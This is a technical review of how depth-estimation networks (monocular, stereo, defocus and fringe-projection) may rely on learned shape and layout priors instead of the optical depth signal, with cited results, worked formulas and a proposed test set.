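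*The 3D Mirage* pairs 468 photographs of street art, murals and similar pictures with crops that remove some of the surroundings, so that a model's depth estimates can be compared with and without that context. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 used the context in the full photograph to correctly produce a flat road, but it predicted obstacles that weren't there when it received only the patterned part.

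To measure false relief, the researchers rescale the depths within the painted area and add up the largest second differences, which are zero for a flat surface. The illusions scored about 861, while edited versions without the illusion scored about 54. The score combines full photographs and crops, so it doesn't show how often models fail when the context is present. As in the fringe benchmark, rescaling removes the size of the relief, so on a wall facing the camera, a slight ripple could score as highly as a deep false hole.

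Yao and colleagues provide clearer evidence that depth estimation can fail even when context is available. They used Depth Anything V2 to produce depth labels for web videos of paintings, printed pictures, screens and holograms, and found its output in the illusion regions "completely wrong". To correct the labels, they marked a nearby part of the same surface, fitted a plane to it and extended the plane across the illusion. For testing, they also recorded 617 real frames in 72 scenes, using a depth camera to measure the reference depth.

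Pictures and screens misled single-image models most easily, while glass and mirrors were harder for methods that match points between views. A mirror has two defensible depths, that of the glass and that of the reflected scene. Yao and colleagues mention that a single-image model may output either one, which makes it hard to control. To call either depth an error, one must first decide which of the two the model should measure.

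The six models in *The 3D Mirage* include transformers and models built on image generators, and they still rely on how scenes usually look despite newer architectures and much more training data. The narrower shortcuts found in 2019 have persisted less, since DPT-Hybrid made some use of size and could detect a fridge without a shadow. There is less evidence on whether today's largest models still depend on the point where an object meets the road.

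People make related mistakes, which is why artists paint these illusions. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared model estimates with human judgments at 16 points in each photograph, after controlling for true depth. Selected models partly reproduced the human errors. These models may use some of the same cues as people, although an ambiguous photograph could also lead two different methods to the same wrong answer. A second photograph taken a step to the side would resolve many of the painted illusions, because points on a painted hole shift between the views like points on a flat road.

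## Stereo and defocus, where a depth signal is present

A stereo pair contains a direct depth signal, disparity, which a single sharp photograph lacks. Blur also indicates depth if the network has information about how the lens was focused. A network that ignored either signal would be relying on a shortcut.

### How a stereo network compares two images

Most stereo networks first run both images through the same convolutional layers, which describe the area around each pixel with a list of numbers called features. For a pixel (x, y) in the left image and a candidate disparity d, many networks then compute a correlation score,

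C(x, y, d) = F_L(x, y) · F_R(x − d, y),

where F_L and F_R are the left and right features. Suppose the left pixel has features (0.6, 0.8), and the right pixels at disparities of 10, 11 and 12 have features (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The scores are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, so 11 is the best match. The scores for all pixels and candidates make up the cost volume, which later layers smooth and convert to a disparity map. On a blank wall every candidate scores the same, and the later layers have to fill in the disparity from the surroundings.

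Networks can bypass this comparison in two main ways. Some, such as PSMNet, place the left and right features side by side in the cost volume without multiplying them. The later layers have to learn the comparison, and because they receive the left features unaltered, they could also estimate depth from the left image alone. Networks that use correlation scores often have a separate context path. RAFT-Stereo, for example, refines its disparity map in repeated steps and uses features of the left image at each one. *Bidirectional Cross-Modal Prompting for Event-Frame Asymmetric Stereo* (2026) warns that a network may rely on this context instead of doing difficult matching. The risk is probably greatest in the paper's set-up, which pairs an ordinary camera with one that records only changes in brightness.

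### Colour shortcuts and the ITSA penalty

Around 2020, stereo networks trained on computer-generated images often failed on real ones. *ITSA* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to two shortcuts. The first is matching points by raw colour, which rendered images allow because their left and right views have consistent colours, but which is less reliable with two real cameras. The second is relying too heavily on the colour, lighting and texture of the left image. Only the second could replace matching, since the first is still a form of matching, though a fragile one. Neither is a shape prior, although texture could help a network recognise familiar objects.

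The researchers tested for these shortcuts by training three networks on Scene Flow, a synthetic data set, and changing the colours of its test images. The table gives the average disparity error in pixels.

| Change to the test images | PSMNet | GwcNet | CFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Different colour changes in each view | 13.98 | 3.13 | 1.34 |
| Left image in greyscale | 37.68 | 8.41 | 1.32 |
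| Right image in greyscale | 9.82 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

Removing the colour from the left image did almost four times as much damage to PSMNet as removing it from the right. This suggests that the left features also influenced the disparity directly, because if matching by colour were the only problem, the damage should be about the same for either image. CFNet was hardly affected, but it had been trained with different colour changes in the two views, so ordinary data augmentation may be enough to remove this weakness.

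Converting both images to greyscale would help separate the two shortcuts, because the views would match again but contain no colour. As a rough indication, PSMNet's disparity was off by more than one pixel at 16.1% of pixels on ETH3D, a set of real greyscale image pairs, which is poor but not a complete failure.

ITSA penalises features that change a lot when the image changes slightly, whether or not they depend on colour, on the assumption that shortcuts are especially sensitive to such changes. Chuah and colleagues began with the information bottleneck, a method that trains features to keep information about the answer and discard other information about the image. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, this method lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 21.8% on digits with coloured backgrounds, which were absent from training. They therefore switched to Fisher information, which measures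 how sensitive the features are to the input.

Minimising Fisher information directly is too expensive for large images, so ITSA approximates it. For each image x with features z, it makes a small change in the direction given by the gradient of the features,

x* = x + ε∇z/‖∇z‖,

and computes the new features z*. The training loss then includes the distance between the old and new features in each view:

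L = L_disparity + (λ/2)(‖z_L − z_L*‖ + ‖z_R − z_R*‖).

On the digits with coloured backgrounds, this raised accuracy to 56.9%. The penalty suits stereo because disparity depends on where matching features are, and moving an object sideways mostly moves its features without changing their values. It could harm the fringe U-Net, where a small shift of the stripes should change the output. Penalising sensitivity there might train the network to ignore the phase.

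ITSA brought large gains on real images. On the KITTI 2015 driving scenes, it cut the share of pixels where PSMNet was off by more than 3 pixels from 29.3% to 5.8%. Most of that improvement came from the altered images, since training on them as ordinary augmentation, without the penalty, reduced the share to 8.6%.

Chuah and colleagues also compared ITSA with the usual remedy of fine-tuning on real KITTI images. For all three networks, ITSA worked better at night and fine-tuning worked better in sunshine. At night, PSMNet had 8.56% bad pixels with ITSA and 16.66% with fine-tuning. Averaged over five kinds of weather and lighting, ITSA was better for PSMNet and GwcNet, and fine-tuning was better for CFNet.

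### Later stereo networks

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Stereo Anywhere*, Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) tested newer networks and retested PSMNet, all trained only on Scene Flow. The table combines both sets of results. It shows the percentage of pixels with an error above 3 pixels on KITTI 2015, 2 pixels on Middlebury (indoor scenes, at half resolution) and 1 pixel on ETH3D.

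| Network | Source of result | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | Chuah and colleagues | 29.3 | 29.1 | 16.1 |
| PSMNet with ITSA | Chuah and colleagues | 5.8 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| CFNet with ITSA | Chuah and colleagues | 4.7 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| PSMNet | Bartolomei and colleagues | 6.78 | 18.79 | 19.75 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Bartolomei and colleagues | 5.44 | 11.15 | 2.59 |
| Stereo Anywhere | Bartolomei and colleagues | 3.93 | 6.96 | 1.66 |

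The two results for plain PSMNet on KITTI are very different, 29.3% and 6.78%. Bartolomei and colleagues used weights released by each network's developers, while Chuah and colleagues trained their own, and the test procedures may also differ. If the lower figure is right, most of ITSA's gain on KITTI came from comparison with a poorly trained baseline, though ITSA would still have a clear advantage on Middlebury and ETH3D. RAFT-Stereo, which was trained without any penalty on shortcuts, did about as well as the ITSA networks on KITTI and Middlebury and much better on ETH3D.

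Stereo Anywhere deliberately adds a prior learned from single images. Depth Anything V2 estimates a depth map for each view, and the network builds a second cost volume from the surface normals in those maps. Bartolomei and colleagues found that training on Scene Flow alone didn't teach the network when to rely on each source. So during training they corrupted parts of one cost volume or the other, by shifting them, blanking them or adding noise, to make the network learn to switch between the two. The prior helps where matching is impossible. At Middlebury pixels visible in only one view, Stereo Anywhere's error rate was 20.34%, compared with 29.06% for RAFT-Stereo.

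The researchers photographed 26 scenes containing flat patterns that look like holes or transparent surfaces, to test whether the prior would override valid disparity. Depth Anything V2 had an average relative error of 53.46%, or 27.92% with a more lenient scale alignment. RAFT-Stereo's error was 5.01% and Stereo Anywhere's was 3.50%. Stereo Anywhere therefore passed this cue-conflict test even though the prior it contained failed badly on the same scenes. However, Yao and colleagues found illusions that misled some models that use two or more views.

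### Do stereo networks learn shapes at all?

If networks generally tend to learn shape priors, they should do so easily in a world with only a few shapes. Tang, Damaraju and Zickler (2026), in *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?*, created such a world from flat regular polygons with up to eight sides. They varied the depth, slant, colour and texture, and in some scenes made an object look nearly the same as its surroundings. A network that had learned the shapes could complete a hidden edge from the visible ones.

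They generated 25,000 training images and 1,000 test images, and compared existing stereo networks with their own diffusion model, HDiT-Stereo. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it in steps, so it can produce several possible answers for the same input. In the table, boundary error is the average disparity error within 2 pixels of a true contour, and contour distance is how far the predicted outline is from the true one. All values are in pixels.

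| Network | Training on polygons | Boundary error | Error over the whole image | Contour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | None | 17.192 | 19.868 | 6.987 |
| FoundationStereo | None | 4.086 | 4.261 | 2.614 |
| RAFT-Stereo | From scratch | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.345 |
| HDiT-Stereo | From scratch | 0.736 | 0.147 | 0.309 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about boundaries, because both networks did slightly worse over the whole image than near the contours. The images seem to have been unfamiliar to them in general. After training on polygons, RAFT-Stereo was very accurate inside and outside the shapes, and its remaining errors were mostly near contours, especially where colour, texture and disparity gave little evidence. The other existing networks showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues consider this consistent with networks not making full use of the regular shapes.

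This is evidence against a general tendency to learn strong shape priors, but RAFT-Stereo's contours were only about a third of a pixel from the true ones, and all the networks in the shape comparison recovered the correct polygon. A network could identify an object as a hexagon and still blur its edge by that much.

The test also concerns outlines, not the surfaces inside them, where the fringe shortcut is suspected. Some polygons had a uniform colour, so their interiors contained nothing to match. The low error over the whole image suggests that the networks had learned to fill such regions with a flat surface, which is a simple shape prior. This wasn't a shortcut, because the signal was missing there. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a depth-regressing network can learn typical surfaces and use them in place of the signal.

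HDiT-Stereo's advantage is small too. Its boundary error was 7% lower than that of RAFT-Stereo trained from scratch, but the error typically varied between scenes by about 0.2 pixels, several times that difference. In 100 scenes with two objects, the researchers also measured the mismatch between the nearer object's predicted and true shapes, using 1 − IoU, which is zero for a perfect match. HDiT-Stereo scored 0.0223 and the other networks scored between 0.0231 and 0.0245. For a disc with a radius of 30 pixels, the gap of 0.0008 between HDiT-Stereo and the next-best network is equivalent to moving the whole edge by about a hundredth of a pixel.

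Tang and colleagues caution that HDiT-Stereo may predict local contours better without having learned more about whole shapes. Their ablations make that explanation more plausible. A basic version that only generated disparity had a boundary error of 0.836 pixels, higher than RAFT-Stereo's. Adding features for matching the two views reduced the error to 0.776, and also training the model to output the distance to the nearest boundary reduced it to 0.736. The existing networks were not given this boundary training. A direct test of shape knowledge would be to cut a corner off a hexagon, camouflage the cut and see which networks restore the corner.

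The diffusion approach is clearly useful when the images fit two interpretations. If two overlapping polygons have the same colour and disparity, either one could be in front. A network that gives one answer has to output one of the two interpretations or an invalid average of them, as with the ambiguous fringe orders. HDiT-Stereo sometimes produced both valid outlines. When the objects were at the same depth, both outlines appeared among 50 samples in 56% of scenes with little overlap, but in only 15% of scenes with the most overlap.

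### Correspondence and priors in VGGT

VGGT appears to use the relation between views, although it is a transformer without a built-in cost volume and could have learned to ignore that relation. Disabling its point-matching attention heads ruined its camera estimates. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) also finds that its attention across images concentrates on a few patch pairs, much like a table of matching points.

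Bratulić and colleagues also tested VGGT with matching patches hidden. They covered selected patches in one image of each rendered pair with white squares and counted how many heads still linked each covered patch to its true counterpart. About half of the heads that had found the match before still did. The estimated camera geometry became only slightly worse, while explicit point-matching methods lost much more accuracy.

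They conclude that VGGT fills in missing matches from learned priors. That may be right, but the heads could also have used the visible parts of the images. Once a network has estimated how the camera moved, a covered point has to lie on a particular line in the other image, and the depth of neighbouring points suggests where on that line. The cameras were also only 10 to 25 degrees apart, so a head that linked patches in roughly the same position might sometimes be right by chance. Covering the same patches in pairs of unrelated images would measure how often that happens.

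In another test, the researchers arranged identical objects in a ring, which makes it hard to match objects between the two views. VGGT did better than the classical methods when uneven lighting made the objects distinguishable, but every method failed when the lighting was completely symmetrical. Here VGGT was using appearance to choose between possible matches, much as a fringe network might use an outline to choose the fringe order.

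### How blur encodes depth

A lens brings only one distance into perfect focus. A point at any other distance spreads into a small disc on the sensor, called the circle of confusion, with diameter

c = (|Z − s|/Z) × f²/(N(s − f)),

where Z is the distance of the point, s the distance at which the lens is focused and f the focal length, all in the same unit. N is the f-number, which is smaller for a wider aperture.

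With a 50 mm lens at f/2.8 focused at 1.7 m, a point 2.0 m away produces a blur disc 0.081 mm wide, but so does a point at 1.48 m, on the near side of the focus. As with a single fringe image, one measurement leaves more than one possible depth. A second photograph focused at 3.1 m resolves the ambiguity, because the disc would be 0.16 mm wide for the farther point and 0.32 mm for the nearer one. A set of photographs taken from the same position with different focus distances is called a focus stack. Blur is most useful at short range. With the lens focused at 1.7 m, moving a point from 10 to 20 m widens the disc by only about 10%.

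### Blur or image content?

Maximov, Galim and Leal-Taixé (2020), in *Focus on defocus*, designed a network to rely on blur. One part estimates how blurred each pixel is in every photograph of a focus stack, and another converts those estimates and the focus distances into depth. They trained it on 1,000 synthetic scenes with objects in random positions, so that scene layout would be a poor guide to depth. Direct links still carry image features to the second part, so the network could still use image content.

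They compared this network with simpler ones on new objects, on new objects with new textures and lighting, and on images taken with a much smaller aperture (f/3 to f/10, compared with f/1 in training). The table gives the mean squared depth errors.

| Input and method | New objects | New objects and appearance | Smaller aperture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp image, straight to depth | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
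| One blurred image, straight to depth | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.134 |
| Focus stack in fixed order, straight to depth | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.103 |
| Focus stack in any order, straight to depth | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| Focus stack in any order, blur then depth | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.042 |

The first row is a control because a sharp image contains content but no blur. The full network's error on new objects and appearance was about a seventh of the control's, so content alone can't explain its accuracy.

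Reducing the aperture puts blur in conflict with image content. The scene looks the same but has less blur, which a network trained at f/1 may interpret as a surface closer to the focus distance. When the network was given one blurred image, its error rose from 0.031 to 0.134, far above the error from content alone, so it evidently relied on blur even when blur was misleading. Maximov and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the full network, whose error rose sixfold. A smaller aperture also removes part of the signal, so the size of the increase reflects more than reliance on blur.

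The benefit of estimating blur first is less clear. Among the networks that accept photographs in any order, estimating blur first reduced the error from 0.034 to 0.007. But a network that estimated depth directly from a stack in fixed order reached 0.012, so a network can learn to use blur without being trained to estimate it. On 13 real scenes taken with a phone, estimating blur first reduced the mean squared error from 0.184 to 0.045, although the reference depths came from an older method, not a sensor.

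Maximov and colleagues tested networks on images rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves the amount of blur unchanged but disrupts cues such as floors being at the bottom. They used photographs of indoor scenes from NYU Depth and added blur computed from the true depths. The network trained only on random synthetic scenes had a root-mean-square error of 0.056 on upright images and 0.073 on rotated ones. Fine-tuning it on NYU Depth reduced the error on upright images to 0.013 but raised the error on rotated ones to 0.111. On three other data sets, fine-tuning also improved upright results and worsened rotated ones.

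Fine-tuning had therefore made the network depend on the usual layout of rooms, even though every image still contained the blur and the architecture was the same. This is strong evidence that training data can create a shortcut in a network already able to use the signal. It also suggests that training on unusual, randomised scenes can help prevent a shortcut, but makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary scenes.

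### Recent defocus models

More recent methods often start from a large single-image depth model and use blur to correct it. *Repurposing Marigold for Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Defocus Blur Cues* (2025) does this with Marigold, a depth model built on an image generator. The method combines a sharp photograph with a blurred one and adjusts the predicted depth until a model of the lens reproduces the observed blur. In a scene with toys, a guitar and a monitor, a version that used only a slightly blurred photograph placed all the objects at similar depths, while the full method recovered their order more accurately.

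That example covers only one scene, and removing the sharp photograph took away some image content as well as the comparison. A better control keeps Marigold's predicted shape and uses blur only to set its scale and offset. Relative depth was more accurate when blur could also change the shape, so blur provided depth information that was missing from the prior.

In *Zero-Shot Depth from Defocus*, Zuo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier defocus networks overfit to single data sets. Their transformer, FOSSA, starts from Depth Anything V2. It adds attention between photographs at each image position and takes each photograph's focus distance as input, so it can find the distance at which a patch is sharpest. They trained it on synthetic blur with randomly chosen apertures, focus distances and blur shapes. On 100 real scenes photographed for a new benchmark, ZEDD, they report a relative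 error 55.7% lower than that of the next best method, DepthPro, which uses a single image.

Much of that advantage probably comes from the focus stack, but the two models also differ in architecture and training. Zuo and colleagues describe FOSSA as robust to changes in aperture, unlike the 2020 network. This could mean that FOSSA estimates depth from which photograph shows each patch most sharply, since the aperture changes the amount of blur but not the distance at which a patch is sharpest. But a network that ignored blur would also be robust. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving FOSSA the same photographs with false focus distances. Its depth estimates would change to match if it used the stack properly, but would barely change if it relied on image content.

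*FocusAnchor* (2026) also combines a large depth model with focus cues, and reports a relative error 9% lower than FOSSA's on the ZEDD test scenes. FOSSA stayed slightly ahead on the loosest accuracy measure, the share of depths within 25% of the truth (0.918 against 0.903). FocusAnchor was trained only on NYU Depth, the same dataset that made the 2020 network dependent on room layout. Its good results on five other benchmarks make simple overfitting to those rooms unlikely, but rotating the test images would be an easy check for the same dependence on layout.

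## New shapes, new distances and new instruments

Rotating a photograph changes its layout but leaves the blur intact. A longer distance or a different projector, however, changes both the picture and the depth signal, so even a network that measures depth correctly may fail.

### Predicting the errors

The simplified instrument from the earlier examples follows Z = 200/d, with Z in metres and d in pixels. Two hypothetical networks use it to output depth in metres. The measuring network has learned this formula and applies it to the displacement of the stripes. The filling network recognises an outline, estimates its distance from its apparent size and adds a typical surface. The table gives the outputs we would expect from each network without retraining.

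| Change | True depth | Measuring network | Filling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar shape | 2.0 m | 2.0 m, correct relief | Wrong relief |
| Familiar shape, farther away | 3.0 m | 3.0 m if the formula extrapolates | 3.0 m if the size rule extrapolates, correct relief |
| Projector 20% farther from the camera | 2.0 m | 1.67 m | 2.0 m |
| Both lenses 20% longer | 2.0 m | 1.67 m | 1.67 m |
| Stripes 10% wider | 2.0 m | A false tilt | 2.0 m |

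The unfamiliar shape is the only change that causes errors in the filling network but not in the measuring network. Moving the projector causes errors only in the measuring network. The disparity rises from 100 to 120 pixels, and the measuring network, still using the old formula, outputs 200/120 = 1.67 m instead of 2 m. The camera and the object have not moved, so the outline is the same and the filling network is still right. A network with the shortcut can therefore be more accurate with a new instrument than one without it.

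A longer lens doesn't help distinguish the two networks, because it enlarges the disparity and the outline by the same factor. With wider stripes, the measuring network still multiplies the stripe count by the old width, so it gets the wrong projector row. For a flat surface at 2.0 m, it would output 1.69 m at camera row 300 and 1.37 m at row 610.

Moving a familiar object to a new distance is a poor test of whether a network measures relief. A drill, for example, has the same relief at any distance, so the network could recall it from the drill's shape. A 10 mm bump shifts the stripes by 0.5 pixels at 2 m but only 0.22 pixels at 3 m. A network that had learned a fixed ratio between shift and depth at 2 m, instead of the whole formula, would output a 4.4 mm bump at 3 m.

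So a drop in accuracy on a new instrument is not evidence of a shortcut, but the size of the error can show what the network is using. If the output falls to 1.67 m when the projector moves, the network is using the stripes. This test requires unscaled depth, because rescaling each view to 0–1 removes any error that multiplies all depths by the same factor. The fringe benchmark's usual scores are computed after this rescaling, so the change would not appear in them.

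### Fringe orders on unfamiliar shapes

A network that measures phase well must also determine the fringe order, which it may get wrong on a new shape. Haroon and colleagues tested this by training versions of PhiCalNet, their phase-output network, to choose among 32 possible orders at each pixel. The test objects were new but within the range of distances used in training. One version calculated the phase from three shifted images with the classical formula and learned only the order.

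| Source of phase | Input images | Part that predicts the order | Correct orders | Object MAE (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 1 | Standard | 36.4% | 799.7 |
| U-Net | 3 | Standard | 50.1% | 595.8 |
| U-Net | 3 | 8.6 times as many parameters | 39.5% | 666.1 |
| Classical formula | 3 | Standard | 19.8% | 1,439.3 |

The networks got at least 91% of pixels right on a spray can, but only 11 to 35% on the wooden boards, magazine stack and power drill. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on shape priors, which were enough for smooth objects and failed on complicated ones. But their evidence for smooth objects comes from one can seen from six sides, and they don't give the accuracy for the bottle, the other smooth object in the test set. A network could also get the can right without a shape prior by counting stripes inwards from the background plane, a method that would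 fail at the depth jumps on a drill or a stack of boards.

Haroon and colleagues also conclude that the problem is ill-posed, but ambiguity alone can't explain errors this large. Every object is between 1.5 and 2.1 m from the camera, so always predicting 1.8 m would give an error of at most 300 mm. All four average errors are at least about twice that. If the network's only problem were ambiguity between the plausible orders, its predictions would have stayed within the 1.5 to 2.1 m range.

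The training loss probably contributed. When the correct order is 14, cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among classes, penalises probability given to order 2 as much as probability given to order 13. Yet the resulting depths can differ greatly. In the first worked example, order 14 puts the point at 2.0 m and order 16 puts it at 7.1 m. The calibration could rule out every order that puts a pixel outside the working range, and repeating the experiment with that restriction would be simple. The network in *Generalized Fringe-to-Phase Framework for Single-Shot 3D Reconstruction* avoids the problem with cross-entropy by predicting a rough absolute phase, so the loss can increase with the size of the error.

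The version with exact phase did worst, which Haroon and colleagues find counter-intuitive. But it had only 0.4 million trainable parameters and probably based each decision on a small patch of the image, where wrapped phase looks much the same in every stripe. The other versions had a full U-Net, which can relate a patch to the rest of the image. Adding each pixel's row number as an input would show how much of the gap comes from missing position information.

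Enlarging the part that predicts the order lowered the validation loss from 1.03 to 0.79 but raised the test error from 596 to 666 mm. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of the training shapes. But the validation objects were also absent from training, so memorising the training objects should not have helped with them. The larger version did better on one set of five new objects and worse on another, which mostly shows that five objects are too few to rank the designs. (Its root-mean-square test error was slightly lower, at 1,041 mm against 1,053 mm.)

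On the spray can, the larger version had average errors of 14 to 20 mm, close to the depth network's overall error of 14.54 mm. It did not need the true fringe order or the object's true depth range, but it did use three images.

### Training images and the optical law

More varied training shapes might help a network learn to measure depth. The best experiment on this question comes from a different optical problem, recovering a transparent object from the pattern it leaves in a beam of light. The object delays the light by different amounts at different points, and the light then travels some distance to a camera with no lens. The quantity to recover is this delay, also called phase, which is unrelated to the phase of a stripe pattern.

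Deng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning*, trained the same network separately on two sets of objects, one patterned with ImageNet photographs and the other with handwritten digits from MNIST. They tested both networks on photographs, digits, microchip layouts and faces, first in simulation and then on an optical bench. The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true objects, where 1 is perfect.

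| Test objects | Simulation: trained on photographs | Simulation: trained on digits | Bench: trained on photographs | Bench: trained on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.932 | 0.578 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| Digits | 0.964 | 0.9998 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Chip layouts | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.736 |
| Faces | 0.969 | 0.758 | 0.951 | 0.805 |

The digit-trained network was almost perfect on digits, where its mean error in simulation was 7.5 times lower than the other network's. Anyone who tested only on digits would have chosen it. It did worse than the other network on everything else, and it turned photographs and faces into sparse, flat patches that resembled digits.

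Deng and colleagues also checked whether the networks had learned the optics. For objects that delay the light only slightly, theory gives the strength with which each spatial frequency reaches the camera:

2 sin(πλz(u² + v²)),

where λ is the wavelength, z the distance to the camera, and u and v the horizontal and vertical frequencies. At some frequencies this value passes through zero and changes sign, which moves the recorded pattern by half a period. In a star-shaped pattern of fine spokes, the spokes therefore appear broken at certain distances from the centre. The photograph-trained network joined them up again, although it had never seen such a pattern, and the digit-trained network did not. A network that merely sharpened edges would have left the breaks in place, so this is good evidence that the photograph-trained network had learned something about the optics.

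Their other measurement is less independent. They divided the frequency content of each camera image by that of the network's output, and the result was much closer to the theoretical curve for the photograph-trained network. Any accurate output would match that curve, however the network produced it, so this mainly confirms that the network was accurate on the test images.

To explain the difference, Deng and colleagues use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly an image uses its brightness levels:

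H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of pixels at each level. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and the maximum for 256 levels is 8. The photographs averaged 7.19 bits and the digits 1.07. Deng and colleagues argue that high-entropy images impose a weaker prior, which leaves the network to learn the optics. But the measure ignores where the pixels are and how much one image differs from the next. Ten thousand copies of one photograph would have high entropy, and a network could simply memorise it. With only two training sets, the experiment can't separate entropy from variety of shape.

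The result fits Marty and colleagues' theory that varied training conditions favour the more complicated rule. It also counts against Haroon and colleagues' claim that more data can't remove a shortcut, because Deng and colleagues changed only the training images.

### Random bumps on a real instrument

The closest thing to such a training set for fringes comes from *Deep Learning for Single-Shot Structured Light Profilometry* (Evans, Devlieghere and colleagues, 2024), which used a printed disc covered with random peaks, troughs and edges. The disc sat under a real projector and camera, and a motor turned it between measurements. The classical method supplied the correct heights. The dataset contains 18,829 pairs of striped images and height maps, each covering 5.3 × 4 mm.

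A patch of random bumps has no object outline, so the filling strategy is of little use. The best network's error on held-out patches was below 2% of the height range. The network also reconstructed a small pyramid and a seashell, neither of which resembles the disc. Evans and colleagues then distorted the stripes, gradually turning the smooth waves into hard-edged blocks. The network continued to work until the waves had lost about 70% of their amplitude, and it failed at 85%. The blocks keep the positions of the stripes but lose most of the grey levels between them, so the network probably relied more on position than on exact brightness.

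The seashell also shows how a calibration error differs from a shortcut. The network's surface was tilted compared with the reference, and correcting the tilt by 0.54 degrees reduced the error from 2.16% to 0.75%, which removed about 88% of the squared error. Such a simple correction would rarely repair a surface that the network had filled in wrongly.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the shell sat at a different angle from the disc, but the classical method should have measured that tilt too. The mismatch may come from the reference plane, which the classical method subtracts explicitly and the network has to learn to subtract. The pyramid was skewed mainly across the stripes, the direction in which a wrong stripe width would tilt a surface. A mild shape prior could also explain the mismatch, if training had biased the network towards level surfaces.

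These results are encouraging for new shapes, but they come from one instrument with a tiny field of view. The surfaces it measured were mostly continuous and of similar material. As Haroon and colleagues point out, the disc doesn't include varied objects that hide parts of themselves. *FPP-ML-Bench* has such objects but no random surfaces. *Double-Shot 3D Shape Measurement with a Dual-Branch Network* (2024) describes a real collection between the two, with 1,000 image pairs of plaster models, boxes and toys, some partly hidden.

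### Longer distances and real hardware

Haroon and colleagues describe the shortcut as a problem that is most visible at long range, but they tested only distances from 1.5 to 2.1 m, so there is no short-range result to compare. They say that tabletop instruments typically work at 300 to 800 mm and endoscopic ones below 100 mm. A wrong fringe order causes a larger depth error at longer range, but this doesn't imply that a network will stop using the phase.

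All three 2026 fringe papers also use the same simulated instrument, with the same spacing, lens and stripe width. Haroon and colleagues say that physical tests support the simulator's model of how fringes form, but they state that they aren't claiming a network trained on it would work on hardware. They expect the same shortcut on any single-image instrument "where shape priors are exploitable". That expectation is reasonable, but the strength of the shape prior depends on the scene, and the simulation includes neither varied surfaces nor shadows.

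Stereo networks trained only on synthetic scenes now transfer well to real ones. They also have an advantage on new instruments because they output disparity, which a separate formula converts to depth. A user who changes the distance between the cameras can enter the new value in the formula without retraining the network.

PhiCalNet should have the same advantage. The wrapped phase at a pixel gives the pixel's position within a stripe, wherever the projector is. After a change of baseline, the U-Net could stay the same while the new measurements went into the calibration layer. A depth-regressing network would need retraining because its calibration is spread through its parameters. This is a practical reason to output phase even if the depth network has no shortcut. However, filters trained on wide stripes could work poorly on much narrower ones.

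### A test set for the missing conditions

The existing simulator could produce most of the missing tests. The tests below change one thing at a time, so that each result has a clear comparison.

| Test | Objects | Distance | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Training objects from new angles | 1.5–2.1 m | Unchanged |
| New relief | Random bumps inside the outlines of training objects | 1.5–2.1 m | Unchanged |
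| New objects | 50 objects absent from training | 1.5–2.1 m | Unchanged |
| New distance | Training objects, enlarged in proportion to distance | 1.0–1.4 m and 2.2–3.0 m | Unchanged |
| New baseline | Training objects and random bumps | 1.5–2.1 m | Projector 20% farther from the camera |
| New stripes | Training objects and random bumps | 1.5–2.1 m | Stripes 32 or 40 projector pixels wide |
| New lenses | Training objects and random bumps | 1.5–2.1 m | Both lenses 20% longer |

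The second row is the most direct test for a shape-prior shortcut, because it keeps the outline and replaces the surface. The bumps should be gentle enough to keep the stripes continuous, so that a wrong fringe order can't explain a failure. Testing fifty new objects instead of five would also make the average error more precise. If the error varies between objects with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the standard error of the average is 2.2 mm for five objects and 0.7 mm for fifty.

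The networks should learn absolute depth without using the true nearest and farthest depths of each view. Training on raw millimetres went badly, but subtracting 1.8 m from every depth and dividing by 0.3 m would put the targets between −1 and 1 with the same two numbers for every view. The results should include the errors of a constant guess and of the classical method, as well as the signal sensitivity S, measured by shifting patches of stripes.

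For the altered instruments, researchers should report the error before and after a correction fitted once per instrument on a separate calibration surface. Fitting it separately to each view would leak some of that view's true depth into the corrected result. After the baseline change, the best single multiplier should be about 1.2 for a network that measures stripe displacement and about 1.0 for one that infers depth from outlines. The new stripes need a correction that can also vary across the image.

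A smaller set of real scans should accompany the simulated one. Haroon and colleagues explain that accurate reference depths are hard to obtain beyond a metre, because laser scanners have millimetre-scale errors and their data are difficult to align with the camera. These problems matter when certifying a sub-millimetre instrument, but much less when a network's error is 4 to 15 mm. The classical method would also provide a reference depth for each pixel, with no alignment needed because it uses the same camera and projector. Ten objects with both plain and printed surfaces would be enough for a first comparison. Moving the projector by 2 cm between two rounds of scans would repeat the baseline test on real hardware.
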